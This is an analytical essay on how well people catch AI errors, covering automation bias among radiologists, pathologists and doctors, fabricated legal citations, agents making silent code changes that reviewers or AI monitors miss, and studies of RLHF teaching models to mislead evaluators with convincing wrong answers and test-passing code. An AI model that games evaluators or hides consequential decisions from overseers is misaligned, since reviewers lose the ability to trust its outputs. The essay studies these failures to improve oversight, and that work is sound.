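*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the opposite mistake, in which AI flags something harmless. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans with a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected readers better in this task than in the mammography experiment, although 30 readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect.

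People deferred even more in a hiring experiment, where the errors were harder to see. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that people choosing between job candidates showed little bias without AI recommendations, but followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. A biased system can recommend a suitable person each time, so the bias appears only in the pattern of its choices. Someone who would have chosen fairly alone might therefore see nothing obviously wrong with any single recommendation.

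### Why pathologists seem to resist wrong advice

An experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives a much smaller number. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

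Some genetic tests need a sample in which at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, a correct AI estimate led an expert to abandon a wrong one.

The 7% can't be compared directly with the much worse mammography results, because the 560 assessments include every case in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong alone. Wrong advice couldn't overturn a correct judgement in any of those. The rate at which experts gave in to wrong advice is 38 divided by the number of times an expert who had been right alone received it, which the paper doesn't report. That rate would be 35% if there were 110 such cases and 17% if there were 220.

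The radiologists' losses can also be averaged over all cases. The very experienced radiologists' accuracy was 37 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions, which made up 30% of the test. Over all 40 mammograms, that is a loss of 11 points, compared with 18 for inexperienced readers. These figures use accuracy with correct suggestions in place of unaided accuracy, so they probably overstate the harm. More than half of the pathologists had over 15 years of experience, so 11% is the fairer comparison for their 7%. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a review of earlier medical studies that found rates between 6% and 11%. Most of the apparent difference between the radiologists and the pathologists therefore arises because the radiologists' loss was calculated only over cases with wrong suggestions, while the pathologists' rate was calculated over all cases.

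The tasks also differ. A radiologist who follows a wrong category gets the case wrong, but a pathologist can move partway towards a wrong estimate, say from 60% to 45%, and still be on the right side of the 25% threshold. The count of 38 leaves out these partial shifts, and the AI's influence on the estimates was considerable. In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55.

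The size of an error matters for the same reason. The mark suggested to the teachers was always wrong by 3 points out of 10, and the checklist showed by how much. A tissue estimate that is a few percentage points off may fall on the wrong side of 25% without looking wrong to anyone. But an expert whose own estimate is close to 25% may cross that threshold on a second attempt even without advice, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. Some of the 38 switches could have happened anyway, and the study can't show how many because it had no group that repeated the task without AI.

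The experts showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 in their final answer when it was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of that difference could come from looking at the image a second time. An expert who examined it more carefully and moved towards the truth would appear to have followed good advice or resisted bad advice, even if they had ignored the AI.

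Experts abandoned a correct judgement 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but with so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

### Catch rates for different errors in one task

Unlike these studies, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) directly compared easy errors with hard ones, in an experiment with 2,784 participants. The *International AI Safety Report* cites this experiment when discussing the effort of correcting AI.

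Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, along with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table. They had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these suggested figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. Each participant checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had wrong suggestions.

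The rate at which participants caught errors depended heavily on the type:

- They caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, where the figure didn't match the table.
- They caught about 77% of errors in which the figure was in the table but belonged to a different year or category of emissions.
- They caught 31% of errors that broke the rules for which figures count as valid, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

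The first type is close to a pure test of obvious errors, because participants only had to compare two numbers on the same screen. They still missed nearly one in five. The last type needed no outside information either, but participants had to understand the rules and apply them to the table. Participants did even worse on one correct suggestion, which looked wrong to people who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% judged it correctly.

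These rates can replace the invented catch rates for System A, which makes obvious errors on 10% of its outputs, and System B, which makes plausible errors on 2%. If reviewers catch 82% of A's errors and 31% of B's, undetected errors make up 1.8% of A's outputs and 1.4% of B's. B is now safer because A makes five times as many errors, while each of B's is only 3.8 times as likely to get through. A high enough error rate can therefore outweigh the advantage of making obvious errors. The participants were online workers without special training, so the gap between the two catch rates could be smaller among people who know the rules well.

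#### When reporting an error takes more work

Beck and colleagues asked half the participants to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to mark it as wrong. People who had to type the figure rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more of the wrong ones.

They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). After the researchers adjusted for other differences, accuracy was about the same in both groups. In signal detection terms, the extra work made people more willing to accept suggestions but not noticeably worse at telling right from wrong. That shift matters mainly where missed errors are especially harmful.

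Two other changes had little effect. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants didn't improve accuracy, though the bonus was only 75 pence and most people had little chance of winning it. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made little difference. Beck and colleagues think participants may already have been trying hard. If so, laziness wouldn't explain the 18% of simple errors they failed to catch.

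People's attitudes made more difference. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Those who liked automation accepted more errors. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey. The study also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people may have differed in other ways that made them better reviewers.

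Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on tables with correct ones. If they had noticed an obvious error, they might have taken longer over it or rejected it much faster. The averages show neither effect, although the two could cancel out.

### Fabricated citations in court

The people in these experiments had little to lose by missing an error. Lawyers have clients and reputations to protect, yet some still submit documents that cite court decisions a language model made up. A fabricated citation isn't strictly an obvious error, but a lawyer can easily catch it by looking it up, which takes only a minute or two.

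Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had roughly tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 cases in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill.

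Publicity doesn't seem to have solved the problem. The first widely reported case dates from 2023. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the developer Willison (2025) recalls hoping at the time that the story would teach lawyers and other professionals not to make the same mistake.

The database shows that failures to catch checkable errors are common enough to trouble courts in many places. It can't show what share of such errors people catch. Suppose that language models put fabricated citations in F draft filings. The person filing catches the problem with probability d, the other side or the judge catches it later with probability c, and the resulting decision reaches the database with probability r. The number of recorded cases is then

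N = F(1 − d)cr.

Only N is known, and it does not show how well filers catch fabricated citations. If c is 80% and r is 50%, 2,000 recorded cases mean that about 5,000 filings with fabricated citations reached the courts. Those filings could be what remained of 10,000 such drafts after filers caught half of them, or of 500,000 after they caught 99%.

In a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says the database doesn't track all fake citations in court filings. It leaves out lawyers who delete an invented case before filing, those whose invented case nobody looks up, and those whose opponent notices but whose judge never mentions it in a decision. The database's rapid growth could therefore mean that more people are using AI to write filings, that judges are looking harder, that filers are checking less, or all three.

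The entries also vary in what the filer could reasonably have caught. Most involve fake citations, but some involve other kinds of fabricated argument. Charlotin includes people without lawyers, such as one who was warned in December 2025 over three fabricated authorities in a California labour dispute. Someone without legal training may not know that citations need checking, or where to check them. Some filers probably don't review the draft at all, so their entries don't show that a review failed.

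Even lawyers who use specialist AI tools have to check the output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research finding that legal AI tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. It also mentions a court rule requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who confirms only that each decision exists can miss that the filing misreports a real one.

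Peer reviewers face a similar problem with research papers, where a quick search may also be enough to expose a fabricated reference. Counting fabricated references in accepted papers would be more informative than counting court decisions in one respect, because researchers could estimate what share of accepted papers contain one. These papers are normally published, so researchers could check all of them or a random sample. To calculate how many fabricated references reviewers catch, researchers would also need to see the papers that reviewers rejected and the original versions of those they sent back for correction.

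A law firm could measure its own detection rate more easily. It would save each AI draft before anyone edited it, have someone look up every citation, and count how many of the fabricated ones remained when the document was ready to file.

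## Do experts notice errors that look right?

Anyone can catch a fabricated court citation with a quick search, but judging whether a diagnosis fits a patient takes training. Reviewers have to rely on their own knowledge to catch errors like a wrong diagnosis.

Researchers in Pakistan tested this by adding deliberate errors to a language model's advice to doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their randomised trial of 44 registered doctors, run from June to August 2025. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got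 recommendations with errors added for three of the six cases.

The trial's public record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Unlike most laypeople, the doctors knew enough to catch these errors, but they had to apply that knowledge to the case.

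| Score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The scoring plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave a top diagnosis two points if it was the best answer and one if it was a reasonable alternative, so a score of 76% doesn't mean that 76% of the diagnoses were right. The broader reasoning score also gave credit for other plausible diagnoses, evidence on each side and sensible next steps.

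Half of the misled group's cases contained no planted error, so these averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, and all six cases were equally hard, the whole 14.4-point gap in the top-diagnosis score came from the three altered cases. On those, the gap would be twice as large, 28.8 points, and the misled group would have scored about 62%.

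NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest did as well as the other group, those who did consult it scored about 49% on the altered cases, a little over half of what they would otherwise have scored. Using the adjusted difference instead of the raw one lowers their estimated score to about 38%.

In the example of Systems A and B, B was safer only if reviewers caught more than half of its plausible errors. Doctors in the trial who were given wrong advice kept between 42% and 68% of their usual score, depending on whether the calculation uses raw or adjusted differences, and all the doctors or only those who consulted ChatGPT. Because that range includes 50%, the trial doesn't settle which system would be safer with doctors checking it. The score also doesn't directly measure caught errors, because a doctor can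 work out the right diagnosis from the case without noticing that ChatGPT's was wrong.

#### What the trial leaves open

No group worked without AI, so some of the gap could be help that the misled doctors didn't get rather than harm from the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier trial that suggests this part is small. In that trial, 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the doctors in Pakistan also gained little from good advice, most of the gap came from the bad advice. However, the two trials involved different doctors and cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also cites evidence that bad advice does harm. In a simulated study of 223 healthcare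 professionals, wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below its baseline.

It's also unclear how much the 20 hours of training helped, because everyone had taken it. Without it, the gap might have been much larger or about the same. The trial shows only that this course didn't remove the problem.

Some of the doctors may also have been inexperienced, since the trial accepted people with provisional registration. Its results describe qualified doctors rather than specialists working in their own field. The doctors had 12.5 minutes per case, nearly 14 times as long as participants in *Bias in the Loop* spent on each emissions table, but in that time they had to make the whole diagnosis and write it up.

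### When specialists do better

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more reassuring results. In this randomised trial, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. According to the paper, cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified its hallucinations, and the combination led to fewer errors overall.

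The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed. If they noticed two in three, for example, the true rate would be nearly 10%. The fall in overall errors is better evidence that the arrangement worked, because it concerns the finished assessments and doesn't depend on the cardiologists noticing every hallucination.

Many of AMIE's hallucinations were also easy to check against the patient's file. In one, the model assumed a patient's sex. In another, it attributed a feature to a heart scan that the scan report didn't explicitly mention. AMIE also corrected itself when the cardiologists asked about a hallucination. When a diagnosis is wrong but the facts behind it are accurate, the doctor won't find a mismatch like these in the file.

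*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this difference explains why AI has helped doctors more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a suspicious spot that software marks during a colonoscopy by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much of the reasoning that the AI was supposed to save. The review presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits the finding, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to corroborate.

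Experience helps somewhat. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training, the more advanced residents had 0.09 times the odds of automation bias. If junior residents followed wrong advice half the time, senior residents would follow it about 8% of the time. The sample is too small to trust the exact figure, and the residents read descriptions of scans instead of the scans themselves. In the mammography experiment, which used real images, experience helped much less, and even the most experienced radiologists usually went wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

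It may also matter whether experts form their own view before seeing the AI's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians resisted misleading AI explanations better than laypeople did, but became noticeably more deferential if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. A doctor who already has a diagnosis in mind can compare it with the AI's and has a reason to look again if the two differ. Most reviewers lack this advantage because they start with a finished draft.

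### Good writing as a misleading cue

Communication scientists at Radboud University studied how fluency affects readers who know something about the subject. Participants who had passed a knowledge quiz rated chatbot conversations that varied in fluency and accuracy, and most still missed the factual errors. Radboud's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

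The result is better evidence that some knowledge of a subject isn't enough to reveal errors than that eloquence is especially powerful. If each quality added a fixed amount to the rating, the result would show that readers value good writing as much as accuracy. But if most people missed the errors, accuracy probably made little difference to the average rating, so fluency may not have made much difference either. Passing a quiz also takes much less knowledge than a professional expert has.

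A conversational style may even keep people from noticing errors that ought to be obvious. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State study in which more conversational chatbots made people less likely to think that machines lack human intuition, even when the information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person's question. But the finding is about people's attitude to the chatbot, and someone who likes a chatbot may still notice that it has said something absurd.

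References can mislead in a similar way, because a tidy list of them makes the text above it look well researched. Machine Learning for Science (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked several chatbots for ten scientific references on health questions. The median completeness score was 40%. None of the 25 attempts produced a fully accurate list, and some of the papers didn't exist.

Experts have good reasons for using these cues on human work, because writing clearly and citing accurately take care, and a careful author is more likely to have got the substance right. But a cue is informative only if it is more common in sound work than in unsound work. Suppose that 80% of human reports are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones are well written. A well-written report then has a 92% chance of being sound. If a language model also produces sound reports 80%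 of the time but writes all of them well, a well-written report from the model has only an 80% chance of being sound. An expert who judges the model's reports as if a human had written them will expect 8% to be unsound, when 20% are.

### One wrong summary, part by part

*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an AI summary that can be checked in full against the original study. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise "Rhyme and reason", which he and Kirsten Jack had published in *Climate Risk Management* in 2018. They had run poetry workshops with two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, and analysed the poems to learn how participants thought about environmental change. Claude wrote, falsely, that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%.

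| Part of the summary | Why a reader might accept it | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | It exists, so a search for it succeeds | Nothing |
| The year, 2019 | Papers often appear online in one year and in print the next | The paper came out in 2018 |
| Poetry helps memory | Rhymes are a familiar memory aid, and "rhyme" is in the title | The study didn't look at memory |
| A gain of 27% | Precise figures normally come from measurements | The study was qualitative and contains no such figure |
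| The confident tone of an abstract | It resembles published research | The model can use this tone for any content |

Some of these cues could mislead an expert more than a layperson. Someone who studies memory knows that rhyme can help people remember things, so the invented finding agrees with what they already believe. A reader who has learned to watch for fabricated references might search for the paper, find it, and feel reassured. An academic would probably overlook the wrong year, because small discrepancies in dates are common.

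Other details should have made an expert suspicious. According to its full title, the paper is about using poetry to talk to underserved audiences about environmental change. A measured gain in memory would be a strange result for such a paper, and for a journal about climate risk. Researchers also seldom describe a single study as proof of anything. An attentive reader could have doubted the summary without opening the paper, but only by stopping to ask whether the finding suited the study.

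Illingworth says he caught the errors only because the paper was his. He now asks for the original source every time, which takes about two minutes. The error is therefore cheap to find once someone decides to look, and the difficulty lies in that decision. If a reviewer looks up a claim like this with probability p, and looking it up exposes the error with probability q, then

d = pq.

If a reviewer recognizes 95% of the errors in the claims they look up, but looks up only one such claim in ten, they catch fewer than 10% of the errors. Knowing the subject better does little to help them recognize the error here, since almost anyone who checked the paper could see that the 27% figure isn't in it. Subject knowledge leads a reviewer to look up more claims only if it makes them suspicious more often.

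### Errors that leave no mark

Illingworth's summary at least contained a false sentence that a reader could check, but an AI agent that has worked on a project for hours may make a decision that appears nowhere in what the reviewer reads. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a set of software tasks around two forms of this problem.

Some errors that look right involve a requirement that nobody wrote down. Sun and colleagues took detailed task documents and deleted several conditions from each, checking that the remaining text still read coherently and gave no hint of what was gone. The code still followed the deleted conditions, so it did things that the document neither required nor ruled out. This imitates a common situation where a user forgets to specify something and the agent has to choose.

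One example is a rule for scoring unanswered questions when comparing AI models. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 65 right. The second model wins by 65% to 60% if blanks count as wrong, but the first wins by 75% to 65% if blanks are excluded. A program that applies either rule runs properly and is consistent with a document that never mentions blanks.

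A programmer who compares the code with the document will find no conflict. Even redoing the work may not help, because the programmer might make the same choice without thinking about it. To discover the problem, someone has to realise that there was a choice and ask the user about it. Whether it is an error may depend on the user's answer, because counting blanks as wrong is reasonable for some purposes. Sun and colleagues argue that users should sometimes hear about even reasonable decisions, if the decisions have important consequences.

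The other form is a silent change of meaning, in which the document stays complete but the code does something different from what the document describes. Sun and colleagues made five such changes in each project. The project's existing tests had to pass before and after each change. A new test, written to expose the change, had to pass before it and fail after it.

In one of their examples, the code should give credit only for answers that exactly match the correct one, but it now gives credit for answers with a similar meaning. If the correct answer is "Canberra", a model that answers "Sydney" might get partial credit because both are Australian cities. The program still produces a believable score, so running the code, as Willison advises, reveals the error only if someone thinks to test an answer that is similar but wrong.

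People can check these changes fairly well once somebody has pointed them out. Human reviewers examined written explanations of all 500 changes and the supporting evidence, and reached final agreement on 468. But reviewers who have to find the changes themselves may miss them all. For example, if an agent has altered five of a program's 200 documented behaviours and a reviewer has time to test 20 at random, the reviewer has a 59% chance of finding none of the five, even if every test works perfectly. Expertise improves those odds only if it helps the reviewer choose what to test. Sun and colleagues tested AI models as monitors, so the scores don't show how often human programmers would succeed.

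#### Papers, proofs and missing alarms

Reviewers of scientific manuscripts face the same problem. Sun and colleagues mention that dropping incomplete records can change the population that an analysis represents. Suppose an agent analyses a trial of 1,000 patients and drops 200 whose records are incomplete. Of the remaining 800, 640 recovered, so the paper reports a recovery rate of 80%. If only 80 of the dropped patients recovered, the true rate was 72%. If the paper doesn't mention the dropped records, even a peer reviewer who knows the field well has no reason to object, because the reported numbers are consistent with one another.

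Experts can also overlook errors in mathematics, even when a program called a proof assistant checks every step of a proof. The program checks that the steps establish the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. If the statement includes a condition that nothing can satisfy, it is true only because it applies to nothing, and a valid proof of it will still pass. Reading the statement and its definitions therefore still requires a mathematician's expertise, and a small change in meaning there can be as easy to overlook as one in software.

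Sometimes an error is hard to notice because it consists of a missing alert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers did, using 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above chance. Doctors saw the false alerts one patient at a time, but a missed case looked the same on the screen as a healthy patient. Even doctors who were good at treating sepsis couldn't tell from single patients how often the model failed.

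### Comparing the two kinds of error fairly

None of these experiments showed the same experts both an obvious and a plausible version of an equally harmful error. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) partly makes this comparison. It asked 419 people online to rate the accuracy of genuine answers, answers with minor hallucinations and answers with major ones. They rated genuine answers as the most accurate and those with major hallucinations as the least. But a major hallucination is both easier to see and further from the truth, so the study can't separate how visible an error is from how bad it is. The participants also weren't experts.

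*Bias in the Loop* showed the same people both simple and harder errors, but the participants had no special training. Comparing their catch rates with doctors' results doesn't help, because the people, the tasks and the time available all differ.

A fairer experiment would keep the harm fixed and change only how easy the error is to see. For instance, an AI could recommend amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, for a patient who is allergic to penicillin. One version of the recommendation would mention the allergy in the sentence before the prescription, while in the other the allergy would appear only in the patient's record. Approving either version would harm the patient in the same way, so any difference in approvals would come from the error's visibility. If the true detection rates were 80% for one version and 60% for the other, researchers would need about 80 independent judgements of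 each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Few people would doubt the direction of the difference, but its size matters more because it determines how many extra errors a hospital could accept in exchange for making errors visible.

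## Do training and scale make errors harder to spot?

People often say that better AI models make fewer errors but the remaining ones are harder to spot. This could happen in two ways. Developers might get rid of obvious errors faster than plausible ones, so plausible errors make up a larger share of those that remain. Or training might turn obvious errors into plausible ones, so a model gets the same questions wrong but more convincingly.

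Eliminating simple errors reduces the number that get past reviewers, but making them subtle increases it. Suppose that a model makes 100 errors per 1,000 outputs, of which 80 are simple and 20 are subtle, and that reviewers catch 82% of the simple ones and 31% of the subtle ones, as participants did in *Bias in the Loop*. Reviewers then miss about 28 errors. If developers eliminate 60 of the simple errors, reviewers catch a smaller share of what remains (57% instead of 72%) but miss only about 17. If training makes those 60 errors subtle instead, reviewers miss about 59.

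A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight has got worse. To find out whether training makes errors harder to spot, researchers need to compare how people judge the wrong answers a model gives to the same questions before and after training.

### From no answer to a wrong answer

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience research project. The models differed in scale, meaning their size and the amount of data and computing power used to train them. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. Others were trained further to follow instructions, in some cases with RLHF.

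The researchers gave the models five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling words, naming the largest city within a given distance of another city, answering science questions, and doing practical jobs such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. They worded each question in 15 ways, collected about 4.2 million answers, and used automatic rules to sort them into correct, avoidant and incorrect. Avoidant answers included refusals, excuses, and text that made no sense as an answer.

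If a is the share of avoidant answers and i the share of incorrect ones, the ratio

i/(a + i)

is the share of a model's failures in which it gives a wrong answer instead of no answer. Suppose that an old model gets 50% of questions right, avoids 40% and gets 10% wrong, while a new one gets 65% right, avoids 5% and gets 30% wrong. The ratio rises from 20% to 86%. The new model is more accurate, but if reviewers catch half of all wrong answers, undetected errors triple from 5% of outputs to 15%.

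In the GPT family, avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, a later version trained with RLHF, and had almost disappeared by GPT-4. Correct and wrong answers both became more common. The shift was weaker in the LLaMA family. Nine LLaMA and BLOOM models came in both raw and instruction-trained versions, which helped Zhou and colleagues separate the effect of further training from that of scale. The instruction-trained versions avoided questions much less often and gave many more wrong answers. Among raw models, wrong answers also became more common with scale.

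Much of the raw models' avoidance was accidental. A model that responds to a sum with unrelated text hasn't detected that the sum is too hard for it. But a reviewer can spot that failure as easily as a refusal, so reviewers still lose a safeguard when it becomes rarer. When the later models avoided a question, their responses more often included an admission of ignorance, but not often enough to offset the overall fall in avoidance.

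#### Where people could catch the errors

Models would be easier to supervise if they failed only on questions that people expect to be hard. To test this, the researchers asked people how likely an average person was to fail each kind of question. Models made more errors on harder questions, but they weren't consistently more likely to decline to answer them. They also failed some easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right.

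Zhou and colleagues then looked for a *safe operating region*, a range of difficulty where either the model hardly ever errs or people catch its errors. In a second study, participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, but the rate was low enough to be safe in very few other areas. Participants could tell when a question was hard, yet they often accepted wrong answers to it anyway.

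The anagrams suggest that how hard an answer is to check matters more than how hard it is to find. Few people can unscramble a 15-letter word quickly, but anyone can compare the letters of a proposed solution with the original. By contrast, checking which city near Toronto is the largest requires a map and population figures.

The newest models in the study date from 2023, so the results describe an earlier period of AI. The researchers also left out systems that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Most of the participants were online workers without relevant expertise, and specialists might have found more safe regions. The study also doesn't establish that wrong answers themselves became more convincing. Models became more likely to name a city when they didn't know the answer, but a wrong city from GPT-4 may look no more plausible than one from GPT-3.

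### Why human approval can reward convincing errors

Zhou and colleagues note that developers' further training has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. RLHF could also make the wrong answers more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain how by distinguishing three things that a developer might measure:

- True correctness is what the developer wants. Establishing it can take several experts with unlimited time, which is too expensive for large-scale training.
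- Human approval is what the developer can collect, usually from people with limited time who miss subtle errors.
- The training reward is an automatic substitute for human approval. It often comes from a *reward model*, a second AI model that learns to predict people's ratings. RLHF adjusts the main model towards outputs that score well on this reward.

Some simple arithmetic shows the problem. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and f the false acceptance rate. The overall approval rate is then

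ct + (1 − c)f.

Training can increase approval by making more outputs correct or by making wrong ones more convincing. Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and raters approve 70% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones, or 55% overall. If wrong outputs become more convincing and raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 67.5% with no improvement in accuracy. To reach the same approval rate through accuracy alone, the model would have to get about 92% of its answers right.

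The incentive to be accurate also weakens as f rises. At first, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.3 points of approval, the difference between t and f. Once f reaches 65%, it adds only 0.05 points. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whichever outputs score well.

The same arithmetic explains why RLHF can work well when raters can check the answers. If they approve 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, each point of accuracy adds 0.9 points of approval. The danger lies in tasks where they can't tell right from wrong, especially if the model finds it easier to sound right than to be right. (Developers can create a similar incentive by penalising the visible signs of a fault instead of the fault itself.)

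### Testing whether RLHF makes errors convincing

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The researchers already had reliable answers for both tasks, because other people had answered the reading questions without a time limit and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

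The researchers used two rewards for the reading task. One came from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments on this task. The other came from a general reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two models. In the programming task, a program earned the reward by passing the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

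The evaluators were 35 freelancers with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 computing and electronics students who knew Python. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after | Evaluators' overall error rate | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
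| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose, but correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise in false acceptance must come from wrong answers becoming more convincing, not from a change in which questions the model failed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

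The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard after RLHF as before. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both cases. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and ran slightly more tests.

Before RLHF, the reading model's explanations for wrong answers sometimes cited irrelevant evidence, or began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After RLHF, they supported the chosen answer throughout, using more believable invented evidence and selected fragments of the passage. In the programming task, the model's incorrect code became more tangled and had fewer of the simple mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

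One pair of wrong programs shows how misleading an evaluator's tests could be. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the problem's official tests but failed the first test the evaluator tried. The one written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the evaluator wrote. Running AI-written code, as Willison advises, protects people less when training has favoured programs that pass the tests they are likely to think of.

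Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than under the original rewards. This suggests that those rewards caused the larger rise, and that optimising a model doesn't inevitably make its errors more convincing.

### What was wrong with the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and concluded that flaws in the training probably explain much of the effect. They found problems in all three settings:

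- With the task-specific reward, the reward model never saw the passage, either when it learned to judge answers or when it scored them. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage.
- With the general reward, the reward model also had to score answers without the passage, and the model in training again saw only the beginning.
- In the programming task, the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

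The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The model therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model lacked the information to identify a correct answer. In the approval formula, t and f were almost equal, so sounding convincing could raise approval much more than accuracy could.

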